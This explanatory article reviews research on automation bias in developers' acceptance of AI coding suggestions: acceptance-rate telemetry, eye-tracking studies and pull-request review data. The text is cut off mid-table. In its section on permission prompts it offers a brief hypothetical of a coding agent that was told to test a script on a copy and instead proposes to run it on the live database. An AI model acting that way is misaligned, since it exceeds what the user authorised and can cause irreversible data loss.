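# Automation bias and the acceptance of suggestions from AI coding assistants and other tools that propose actions

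## What is automation bias, and where can it enter when software proposes actions?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists began studying it under that name in the 1990s, in experiments where people flew simulated aircraft with a computer aid. In software development, an AI coding assistant proposes code, and the developer can accept, edit or reject each suggestion. A coding agent is a language-model tool that also runs commands and edits files, often after asking the user for approval. In both cases, a person should check the proposal before it takes effect, and this safeguard works only if they do.

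Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system proposed it, as when a developer accepts a line of code that deletes the wrong records. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a developer forgets to make a backup because no warning appeared. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that such over-reliance can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

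Rejecting every proposal does not solve the problem, because appropriate reliance means accepting sound proposals as well as rejecting unsound ones. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately and disuse when they reject its capabilities. They add that reliance is usually a matter of degree. For example, a developer who accepts a suggestion and then tests it has relied on the assistant, but not blindly.

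### The simulated-flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which demanded the most constant attention. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and for six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.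 The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these rates as 41% and 3%. The scoring was lenient because any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing the event. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

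Yet the aid raised the average score. Over all 100 events, Skitka reports 88.67 correct responses with the aid and 83.68 without it. According to the published abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which is true on the events where the aid failed, but not overall. On those events, the aid introduced errors that the unaided students hardly ever made.

Professional pilots did no better in a related test than undergraduates working for course credit. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false message about an engine fire. The pilots had been told beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Almost all of them shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

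The mechanism behind these numbers may well carry over to code, but the percentages should not, because the students could check the aid at a glance against instruments on the same screen that they knew to be perfect. Developers have no such instruments. They have to check a suggestion by reading it and working out what it would do, which takes longer and can itself go wrong.

### Trust, complacency and attention

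Trust and automation bias are different. Trust, in Lee and See's sense, is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It influences reliance, especially, they argue, where the automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely. But a person can trust a tool and still check its output, or distrust it and click "allow" anyway because a deadline is close. In the flight experiment, the aided students underrated the aid, estimating that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong directives.

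Complacency, unlike automation bias, is a reduction in monitoring. An operator who stops looking at the gauges is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. Automation bias occurs in the decision, when the operator acts on a bad directive or fails to act because the system gave none.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. Researchers had mostly treated these as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention connects them. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and a manual task competes with monitoring the automation. On their account, a system's record of reliability and the person's own disposition affect how likely the person is to rely on it. When the person is busy, their attention then drifts away from the raw information. If the system fails at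 that moment, they may miss the event or carry out a faulty directive. If it does not fail, or fails without visible consequences, they learn to see skipping the check as harmless and check less the next time. Noticing a failure tends to make them check more.

Someone may never look at a gauge that contradicts the automation, may look at it without taking it in, or may take it in and discount it. This makes code review hard to assess, since a log can record that a reviewer opened a file and scrolled to the end but not whether the reviewer understood it.

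Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it, although training can help somewhat. In a second flight study, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" on every directive made a difference to either kind of error, and instructing students that they must verify directives brought no significant improvement. Students who had the two errors explained to them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, against 3.84 for students with the normal training. They still followed more than two in five wrong directives, and their omission errors did not fall.

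Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that automation bias persists with present-day AI, based on evidence from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its size and duration appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The effect of effort fits the attentional account, but it also fits a simpler explanation in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

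### One script, three decisions

The value of a check depends heavily on where in the process it happens. Suppose a developer at an online shop wants a script to delete the accounts of customers who have not logged in for three years. The assistant writes a filter that tests the date the customer opened the account instead of the date of the last login. If run on the live database, the script would delete the account of every customer who joined more than three years ago, including those who bought something yesterday.

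The developer may first see this filter as an inline suggestion, a few lines of grey text that appear in the editor while they are typing. One keystroke accepts it. The developer can see the rest of the file but usually not the database, so they have to work out from the name of a date field whether the filter picks the right customers. Accepting the suggestion changes only the text of the file, and another keystroke undoes it, so the mistake has not yet harmed anyone.

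The next step is the pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review before it joins the shared code. The reviewer sees the added and removed lines side by side, a description of the change and the results of automated tests. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace this workflow to the 2000s and 2010s, when reviews generally took hours to a day and projects required explicit approval before merging. They also report that reviewers often lack the reasons behind a change. This reviewer would need those reasons, because the code correctly deletes old accounts, and only someone who knows that the shop meant inactive accounts can see the fault. Approval lets the team merge the script, but the deletion happens when the script runs, perhaps that night on a schedule, or within minutes if the team deploys every merge automatically. The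 team can easily reverse the merge before then, but reversing it afterwards restores only the old code, not the deleted accounts.

The last decision comes at a permission prompt, where an agent asks the user to approve one action before it runs. Here the agent asks to run the clean-up script on the live database. The user sees a one-line command, perhaps with a short explanation, and buttons to allow or deny it. The faulty filter is inside the script, so the prompt may not show it. If the user allows the command, deletion begins at once. Recovery then depends on having a recent backup, and the shop may still lose whatever customers did after that backup.

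Commission errors are possible at all three points, since at each one someone can let the faulty filter through because the tool proposed it. Omission errors are less obvious. If every automated test on the pull request passes, the reviewer may conclude that the script is safe, although no test compared the two dates. A permission prompt without a warning can have the same effect.

Real projects do not always go through the three decisions in this order. An agent can write the script and ask to run it within the same minute, and the permission prompt is then the only check. Auto-approve is a setting that lets an agent's actions run without this prompt. No check then remains unless the developer has set up an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a human. Many prompts concern harmless steps, such as listing the files in a folder, and answering a long run of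 them can cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention as the prompts accumulate. The user may then approve overreach, an action beyond what they asked for or authorised, without checking it. For example, an agent told to try the script on a test copy might propose to run it on the live database.

### Measuring acceptance, and when not reading is reasonable

Three rates describe what people do with proposals. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong or harmful proposals that the user accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that the user, or an automated reviewer, rejects. As conditional probabilities:

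- acceptance rate = P(accept | proposal shown)
- false acceptance rate = P(accept | proposal shown and wrong)
- false rejection rate = P(reject | proposal shown and sound)

Appropriate reliance means keeping the last two rates low. In the flight experiment, the false acceptance rate was 65%. These rates exclude the 41% of unprompted events that the aided students missed, because those events came with no proposal to accept or reject.

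If q is the share of proposals that are wrong, and users either accept or reject each one, the three rates fit together as follows:

acceptance rate = (1 − q) × (1 − false rejection rate) + q × false acceptance rate

In a hypothetical case, 5% of proposals are wrong and users reject 10% of the sound ones. If users accept 60% of the wrong proposals, the overall acceptance rate is 88.5%. If they accept only 10% of the wrong proposals, it is 86%. When errors are rare, the acceptance rate therefore differs little between careful and careless users.

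Nor does it follow that a user who accepts without reading is biased. Reading takes time, and it pays only when the expected saving is larger than the cost:

q × (chance that reading catches the fault) × (loss if nobody catches it) > cost of reading

Suppose one inline suggestion in twenty is wrong, reading catches 80% of the faults, and each fault that slips through takes ten minutes to repair later. Reading then saves 0.4 minutes per suggestion on average, so if it takes a full minute, it makes more sense to accept the suggestion and let the tests find any problem. Now suppose only one deletion command in a thousand is wrong, but restoring the data takes three eight-hour days. If a minute of reading again catches 80% of the errors, it saves about 1.15 minutes on average and is just worthwhile. Without a backup, the case for reading is much stronger. Accepting without reading can therefore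 be reasonable when errors are rare, quick to fix and reversible, and unread acceptance alone does not prove bias.

In the flight experiment, blind obedience was a decent strategy. A student who obeyed the aid every time and did nothing otherwise would have got 88 of the 100 events right, compared with an average of 83.68 for the students who worked without it. The 65% still looks like bias because the students had a better strategy available. A glance at instruments they knew to be accurate would have exposed each wrong directive. There is little sign that they gained anything by skipping these checks, even if they were saving their attention for the joystick. The aided students did not track the target significantly better than the others, and they did not find the task easier.

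That suggests a test for the cases that follow. Accepting a suggestion unread points to automation bias when contradicting information was available, checking it would have taken little effort compared with the likely harm, and the person went ahead anyway. The difficulty is that a developer has to estimate q from experience. Someone who rarely reads suggestions learns about the faulty ones only when they cause visible trouble, so the estimate can stay too low for a long time. With the clean-up script, the developer might not learn that the estimate was too low until the accounts were lost.

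## How often do developers accept code suggestions, and what does that rate measure?

Developers accept roughly a fifth to a third of the suggestions that general-purpose coding assistants show them. These figures come from telemetry, the usage data that an editor sends back automatically, and most are from companies reporting on their own products.

In one of the earliest published acceptance rates, GitHub researchers Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) report in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* that users of the assistant GitHub Copilot accepted 27% of the completions they saw. At Meta, Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2024) report a rate of 22% in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* for CodeCompose, an assistant that only the company's own engineers use. Users of Ansible Lightspeed, a Red Hat and IBM tool for the system administration language Ansible, initially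 accepted a much higher share, 65.9%, according to Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, who also list older figures from Google. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) cite a field deployment of Copilot at ZoomInfo and add results from a plugin at their own research centre.

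| Tool | Published | Sample | What counts as accepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2022 | Users of the free technical preview | Any displayed completion that the user inserts | 27% | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Google's internal tool | By 2024 | Over 10,000 users (single-line), over 5,000 (multi-line) | Initial acceptance, whatever happens later | 25% single-line, 34% multi-line | Sahoo and colleagues |
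| CodeCompose (Meta) | 2024 | 4.5 million suggestions, 16,000 developers | Acceptance of a suggestion displayed for at least 750 milliseconds | 22% | Murali and colleagues |
| Ansible Lightspeed | 2024 | 62,099 suggestions, 3,910 returning users | Initial acceptance | 65.9% | Sahoo and colleagues |
| Ansible Lightspeed | 2024 | The same | Accepted and kept, with less than half edited and no change to the critical part | 49.1% | Sahoo and colleagues |
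| GitHub Copilot at ZoomInfo | 2025 | ZoomInfo's developers | Acceptance in daily work | About one third | Al Awad and colleagues |
| Research-centre plugin | 2025 | 9 active developers | Insertion without asking for another suggestion | 18.4%, later 34.2% | Al Awad and colleagues |

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports its live test results as changes relative to the models already in use. Those changes are enough to choose between two models, but they don't show how often people accept suggestions, so the newer Copilot results do not extend this series.

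Each company decides which suggestions to count, and those decisions can change the acceptance rate by more than the difference between CodeCompose and Copilot. The rates in this table are therefore not a reliable way to rank the tools or the diligence of their users.

### Which suggestions count as shown

An inline suggestion often disappears at the developer's next keystroke, and many vanish before anyone could read them. Suppose 1,000 suggestions appear, 300 vanish within 750 milliseconds, and the developer accepts 220 of the others. The acceptance rate is 22% if all 1,000 suggestions are counted, but 31% if only the 700 that stayed on screen are counted. CodeCompose's 22% excludes short-lived suggestions, so it would probably be lower if it included every suggestion shown.

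Murali and colleagues set the 750-millisecond minimum so that developers had time to see and understand each suggestion. Because CodeCompose proposes one line at a time, that may be long enough to recognise a short, familiar line, but not to look up whether a function exists or takes its arguments in the suggested order. If applied as written, the rule also excludes every suggestion that developers accepted in under 750 milliseconds, and they are the least likely to have checked those.

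Suggestions that nobody accepts are just as hard to interpret. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) separates the acceptance rate from a cancel rate, which covers only explicit cancellations such as pressing the escape key or clicking elsewhere. If the developer keeps typing, the suggestion counts as neither accepted nor cancelled. At Al Awad's research centre, by contrast, thirty seconds of inactivity counted as a rejection. Some of those developers may have judged the code inadequate, while others never looked at it. Treating every unaccepted suggestion as a deliberate rejection would therefore overstate how often developers read a suggestion and turn it down.

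A company can also raise the rate by showing fewer suggestions. Al Awad and colleagues built a filter that used typing speed, pauses and similar signals to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion, and withheld it if acceptance was unlikely. Before the filter, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422, or 34.2%. Most of this increase comes from the smaller denominator, since the 486 acceptances are only 22.2% of all 2,190 requests. The study compared two periods without random assignment, and only nine developers used the plugin regularly. It gives no evidence that they read the suggestions more or less carefully than before.

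The denominator probably explains much of Lightspeed's high rate too. Lightspeed makes a suggestion only after the user has described a task and pressed Enter, so the user has just asked for one. Sahoo and colleagues also included only people who used the tool on at least two days, which excludes those who tried it once and gave up. They stress that Lightspeed does one narrow job, while Copilot and CodeCompose support many languages.

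### Suggestions, lines and whole patches

A one-word completion and a twenty-line function normally count equally toward an acceptance rate. A developer who accepts one twenty-line suggestion and ignores four single-line ones has accepted 20% of the suggestions but 83% of the lines. At Meta, engineers accepted 22% of CodeCompose's suggestions, but the accepted suggestions made up only 8% of the characters they entered, excluding large pastes and automatic restructuring.

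The acceptance rate and the amount of accepted code can also change independently. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) compared a new model for predicting edits with a conventional one among users of a live product. The acceptance rate stayed about the same, but the number of accepted lines per user rose by 9.6%. The acceptance rate alone would not have shown that more code was entering the project and needed checking.

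A coding agent's suggestion can be an entire repair. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent at Meta that tried to fix failing tests and submitted each solution as a diff, Meta's term for a pull request. Engineers accepted and merged 25.5% of nearly 1,600 diffs over three months. The paper compares this with the 21% and 22% that earlier work found for completions, and presents it as a good result because repairing a test is much harder than finishing a line. Repair is harder, but the rates describe different behaviour, so their similarity is no evidence that developers scrutinized both kinds of suggestion equally. A developer accepts a completion with one keystroke while writing code, whereas the engineers had to decide whether to merge a finished change that had already passed automated validation and a language-model judge.

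### What remains after acceptance

A developer can accept a suggestion and delete it ten seconds later. The retention rate accounts for this by counting only the share of accepted code that remains, unedited or nearly so, after a stated time. Ziegler and colleagues checked Copilot's completions after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. They counted a completion as unchanged if it was identical, and as mostly unchanged if the edits amounted to less than a third of its length. They reasoned that a developer who accepts a wrong completion spends time reviewing it and then more time removing it.

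Lightspeed's telemetry shows how much can happen after the keystroke. Of the 40,938 suggestions that returning users accepted:

- they left 60.6% untouched;
- they edited less than half of another 13.9%;
- they rewrote at least half of 6.6%;
- they deleted 18.2%.

In the remaining 306 cases (under 1%), the edits were small but replaced the module, the part of an Ansible task that determines what action it performs. Sahoo and colleagues count only the first two groups as "strong" acceptance. These two groups make up 30,483 of the 62,099 suggestions shown, which is the 49.1% in the table, and about three quarters of the suggestions users initially accepted.

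One explanation Sahoo and colleagues offer for the deletions is that users found several lines of grey text hard to review, so they accepted the suggestion first and read it properly afterwards. Others may have been trying out prompts and throwing the answers away. The logs don't show which happened, but either way it would be wrong to count all of those 7,436 acceptances as lapses in attention.

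Sabouri and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development*, also found that developers often revised their first judgement. They surveyed 29 developers and then observed ten. Developers eventually kept only 52% of the original suggestions, and most often judged a suggestion by whether they could understand it and whether it seemed correct. The 52% is more comparable to the retention figures than to Copilot's 27% because it reflects changes of mind. The exact percentage deserves little weight because the study had so few participants.

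The most detailed data on coding agents come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers of more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records their work with agents and tracks which lines the agent wrote and which the person wrote. Of all the code that agents produced, 59.4% made it into a commit, a saved version of the project. The figure is 65.4% if the agent's rewrites of its own work are not counted against it. Most of the code that was lost, about 30% of all agent-written code, was code that users chose not to commit.

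In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the person and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues say that this could reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny from the user, and their data do not show which. There is some reason to suspect less scrutiny, because the almost fully agent-written code also introduced more security findings per line. Such sessions grew from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months, so the question is becoming more pressing. The sample consists of early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and they may well be more attentive than most users.

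### Survival after merging

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked what happened to 648,959 lines of code after they were merged, using 2,794 pull requests from 215 open-source repositories. By the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge, later commits had changed or deleted 34.5% of the lines written by humans. The share was 24.1% for four agents that work under a developer's supervision, mainly Copilot and Codex, and 38.0% for Devin, a more autonomous agent.

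These percentages give every pull request equal weight. The paper illustrates why with an invented repository in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, while 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code changed is 91% when weighted by line but 1% when weighted by pull request. In the real data, weighting by line lowers Devin's share from 38.0% to 23.6%, below the human figure, largely because one pull request supplied over 40% of Devin's lines.

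In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same researchers, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), ran 88 analyses with different definitions and statistical methods to test how far such choices decide the answer. When they compared Devin's code with human code across repositories and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people or agents modified Devin's code sooner. But one commit often changes many lines of the same repository, so those lines are not separate evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed the difference, no more than chance would produce. For the supervised agents, whose code generally lasted longer than human code, the choices changed the size of the effect but almost never its direction.

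That durability shows how much agent-written code a project keeps, but not whether anyone examined the code beforehand. Code can last because it works, or because nobody has looked at it since. It can also change for reasons other than faults. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code, and many of the rest were improvements and new features.

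### Two developers with the same acceptance rate

Even a perfectly standardised acceptance rate would not show how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong, which matters most for automation bias. Suppose two developers each see the same 1,000 suggestions, of which 400 are right and 600 are wrong. Both have an acceptance rate of 30% if Developer A accepts 290 right suggestions and 10 wrong ones, and Developer B accepts 120 right ones and 180 wrong ones.

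| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 300 | 300 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |
| False acceptance rate | 10 of 600, or 1.7% | 180 of 600, or 30% |
| False rejection rate | 110 of 400, or 27.5% | 280 of 400, or 70% |
| Share of accepted code that is wrong | 3.3% | 60% |

A and B look identical on a company dashboard. But B accepts 30% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones, as would happen if B chose at random, so the code B accepts is as faulty as the suggestions overall. A accepts very little faulty code but also rejects more than a quarter of the good code.

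How much, then, can someone infer from an acceptance rate alone? Let *a* be the acceptance rate and *q*, as before, the share of suggestions that are wrong. The false acceptance rate is highest if the user spends every acceptance on a wrong suggestion, and lowest if the user accepts all the right ones first:

max(0, (a − (1 − q)) / q) ≤ false acceptance rate ≤ min(1, a / q)

With *a* = 30% and *q* = 60%, it can be anywhere between 0% and 50%. So even someone who knows exactly how many suggestions were wrong can't learn much about it from an acceptance rate of 30%.

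Very high acceptance rates are more informative. If a user accepts 90% of suggestions and 20% of all suggestions are wrong, the user must have accepted at least half of the wrong ones, because only 80% were correct. This calculation needs an independent estimate of the share of suggestions that are wrong. Telemetry does not provide one, so somebody has to test the suggestions or deliberately plant faults in them.

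Measuring retention helps a little, but it reflects only the faults that developers find. Suppose that failing tests expose half of the wrong suggestions within ten minutes, and the developers remove them. A then keeps 295 of 300 accepted suggestions (98%) and B keeps 210 (70%), so the dashboard now shows a difference between them. But the 90 wrong suggestions still in B's code count as retained, like the good ones. If the tests had exposed none of the faults, both developers would have had a retention rate of 100%.

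Low retention can also come from careful work. A third developer might accept all 1,000 suggestions to read them properly in the file, then delete all but the 290 right and 10 wrong ones that A chose. That developer would look reckless, with a 100% acceptance rate and a 30% retention rate, but would end up with the same code as A.

Sorting suggestions into right and wrong is a simplification. Ziegler and colleagues mention a survey on translating code between programming languages in which developers tolerated, and even valued, some erroneous suggestions. A flawed suggestion can save typing if the developer means to correct it. It is fair to call this a false acceptance only if the error remains when the developer has finished.

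An editor's log can show that a person accepted a suggestion, how soon after it appeared, and whether the text later changed. Some patterns justify a closer look, such as a long suggestion that someone accepted almost instantly and never edited, but the developer may have recognised code they were about to type. Whether an acceptance was unreviewed depends on what the person did between seeing the code and relying on it. Much of that happens outside the log, such as reading the code, running the program, or getting a colleague's review.

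### Why companies track it anyway

The acceptance rate is easy to collect because the editor records it automatically for every user, and it responds quickly when a company changes its model. One published study also links it to perceived productivity, which companies care about. Ziegler and colleagues invited 17,420 Copilot users to a survey and matched 2,047 responses to usage data. The respondents rated twelve statements, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into a single score. The acceptance rate correlated with that score at 0.24, more strongly than any other usage measure they tried, including every measure of whether developers kept the code they accepted.

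A correlation of 0.24 is modest. Acceptance rates account for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in how productive people felt. The direction of influence is also uncertain, since people who like a tool may accept more of its suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the rate only for coarse monitoring and say that finer questions need other methods.

Retention may have come second because the survey asked about people's experience, and a suggestion that arrives at the right moment may feel helpful even if it needs repair later. This matters for automation bias because a company that tunes its product to raise acceptance has evidence from this study that users will feel more productive, but none that they will catch more faults. B scores as well as A on acceptance.

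Developers' sense of their own productivity is also unreliable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers estimated afterwards that AI had shortened them by 20%. They used early-2025 tools, mainly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues caution that later models might speed up the same work. The trial does not refute the link that Ziegler and colleagues found between acceptance rate and perceived productivity. But it gives a reason not to treat that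 perception, or an acceptance rate that partly tracks it, as a sign that the accepted code was worth accepting.

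## How closely do developers read AI-written code before it is merged?

Developers check much of the AI-written code they accept, but often only after accepting it, and often by running it instead of reading it. Human review of pull requests tends to become less common as AI writes more of the code. The evidence comes from researchers who watched developers at work, tracked their eye movements or examined review records.

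### Accepting first and checking later

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, gave 21 programmers up to 20 minutes for a coding task using GitHub Copilot as of August 2022. Right afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled each segment with what they had been doing. On average, they spent 22.4% of the session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, including writing new code (14.1%). All but one spent at least a tenth of the session verifying suggestions.

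Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it but planned to do so later. They used the label for this 61 times. Some people do this to see the code in the editor's usual colours instead of grey, and others do it to see what Copilot will suggest next. When Copilot proposed one line at a time, a line could call a function that did not exist yet, so there was little point in judging that line alone.

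The programmers went back to many of these suggestions, and in 53.2% of cases they verified the code immediately after accepting it. They edited 53% of the suggestions whose verification they had deferred, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. They spent an average of 3.3 seconds checking a deferred suggestion before accepting it, but 15.2 seconds when Mozannar and colleagues included the time afterwards. A log that ended at acceptance would therefore have left out nearly four fifths of the checking time. This supports Sahoo and colleagues' explanation for the deletions in Ansible Lightspeed, that some users accept a suggestion in order to read it.

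The remaining 46.8% of cases are harder to judge, because the programmers may or may not have returned to that code later. The setting probably also encouraged checking, because the programmers knew that researchers were recording them and 11 of the 21 had never used Copilot before. Their labels show that they were thinking about a suggestion, but not how well they understood it.

### Copilot compared with a human partner

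In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), 21 students worked on a Minesweeper game, spending 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes pair programming with a human partner. An eye tracker recorded their fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and 15 students produced usable recordings.

The students spent 12% to 16% less time looking at each token (a word or symbol in the code) with Copilot than with a human partner. They averaged 2.10 fixations and 585 milliseconds per token with Copilot, compared with 2.38 fixations and 696 milliseconds while typing beside a partner, and 2.33 fixations and 664 milliseconds while watching the partner type. Al Madi considers the difference a possible sign of automation bias, and also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection.

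The difference is modest and has other possible explanations. The students tended to produce more code with Copilot, so each token would have received less attention even if they had read for as long. People also look at code as they type it, which adds fixations unrelated to checking, although this cannot explain why students looked longer while a partner was typing. The averages also cover whole sessions, not just the lines that Copilot wrote.

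In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied what programmers said as they worked. They randomly assigned 19 students at Saarland University to work in pairs (six sessions) or alone with Copilot (seven sessions). Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager. The pairs talked to each other, while the students with Copilot thought aloud.

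The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each beginning when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge. An episode ended in "assimilation" if the person came to understand what their partner or Copilot had contributed. It ended in "trust" if they accepted the contribution without fully understanding it, as in the paper's example, "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." Episodes ended in trust more than twice as often with Copilot as in human pairs.

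Sven Apel, whose group ran the study, attributes this to "a certain degree of complacency" in Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025). But the version of Copilot in the study offered only completions, so a student who did not understand one could not easily ask about it, whereas a human partner could answer in seconds. Many current assistants accept questions, so that obstacle is smaller now. Thirteen sessions are also a weak basis for a general claim, because all the episodes in one session reflect the habits of the same one or two people.

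But about an eighth of the conversation episodes ended because the pairs got sidetracked, which almost never happened with Copilot. Copilot also reminded some students of details they might have missed, such as the command that saves changes to the database.

### What "trust but verify" means in practice

A more recent study seems to contradict this. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) observed 76 people with programming experience, mostly recruited from university courses. Of these, 62 used whatever AI assistants they liked, mainly ChatGPT, and 14 worked without AI. Participants had 25 minutes either to manage projects through GitHub's programming interface or to build and query a database. They then labelled their own screen recordings. Wu and colleagues describe a "trust but verify" sequence, in which developers use AI suggestions but remain critical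 of them. One participant said, "I always need to double-check what ChatGPT gives me".

The evidence for verification is weaker than the name implies. The sequence runs from understanding the context, to implementing code, to planning new code, none of which is a check. The interpretation relies partly on interviews with 14 volunteers. Participants with AI labeled more of their time as evaluating suggestions, but those without AI had no AI suggestions to evaluate.

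The labels show a clear shift from reading to running code when participants used AI. Running code took up about 10 percentage points more of the labelled intervals, while reading and comprehension, which can include instructions as well as code, took up about 15 points less. Participants often pasted in the AI's code, ran it, and moved on if it worked.

This makes the conflict with the earlier studies smaller than it appears. An eye tracker might well have shown Wu's AI group reading less, while someone counting test runs would have concluded that they checked more. Wu's tasks also encouraged running the code, because a successful call to GitHub or a change in the database is visible at once. The comparison groups differed too. Al Madi and Welter compared Copilot with a human partner who could ask questions, while Wu compared people using AI with people working without it. Wu's groups were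 also not random. People who rarely or never used AI went into the group without it, so some of the differences may come from the people rather than the tools.

Running code can reveal errors, but only in the cases that someone runs. A script meant to delete inactive accounts might check when a customer opened an account instead of when they last logged in. If the oldest accounts in the test database are also the inactive ones, the script will delete the right accounts and the developer will see nothing wrong. In Wu's study, only 10 of the 32 AI users who finished every subtask solved them all correctly.

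### Reading code as a reviewer

People may read more closely when reviewing is their whole task. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. The same passage had the label for some reviewers but not others, so code quality cannot explain the results.

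Reviewers looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage but made little difference on very short ones. But the length of the jumps between eye fixations did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat jump length as a measure of thoroughness, because short jumps indicate line-by-line reading and long ones indicate skimming. By that measure, reviewers did not read the supposedly AI-written code in finer detail, although many told the interviewers that they had reviewed it more thoroughly.

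Suspicion of AI may not explain all of the extra time. The editor highlighted the labelled passages, and each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen reviewers said they used the prompt, some as a requirement to check the code against and others as documentation. It is also unclear whether the extra time helped, because the researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the reviewers found.

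Al Madi's students were writing a program and gave Copilot's code a little less attention than code written with a partner. Khojah's practitioners were asked to review code and gave supposedly AI-written code at least as much attention as the rest. This difference in role could explain both results, though the studies also differ in their participants and in the AI tools they knew. If role does matter, how closely code is read before it is merged depends heavily on whether anyone reviews it after its author has accepted it.

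### Who reviews the pull request

In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone other than the author. Reviews were rare even for contributors with relatively little ownership of a project's code, whose work others might be expected to check closely. Their pull requests with AI averaged 0.03 reviews and merged after 0.62 days, compared with 4.76 reviews and 1.82 days for pull requests such contributors wrote without AI.

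*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same finding to Gao and colleagues and describes it as fewer *recorded* comments and reviews. A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything, so fewer recorded comments do not necessarily mean less careful reading. People may also use AI for smaller or more routine changes, which could make a quick merge reasonable.

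*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests by agents and by humans within the same repositories, which removes differences between projects. Agent-written pull requests received a review slightly more often than human-written ones, in 71.08% of cases. The larger difference was in who did the reviewing:

| Who reviewed, among reviewed pull requests | Written by an agent | Written by a human |
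|---|---|---|
| AI agents only | 57.63% | 52.93% |
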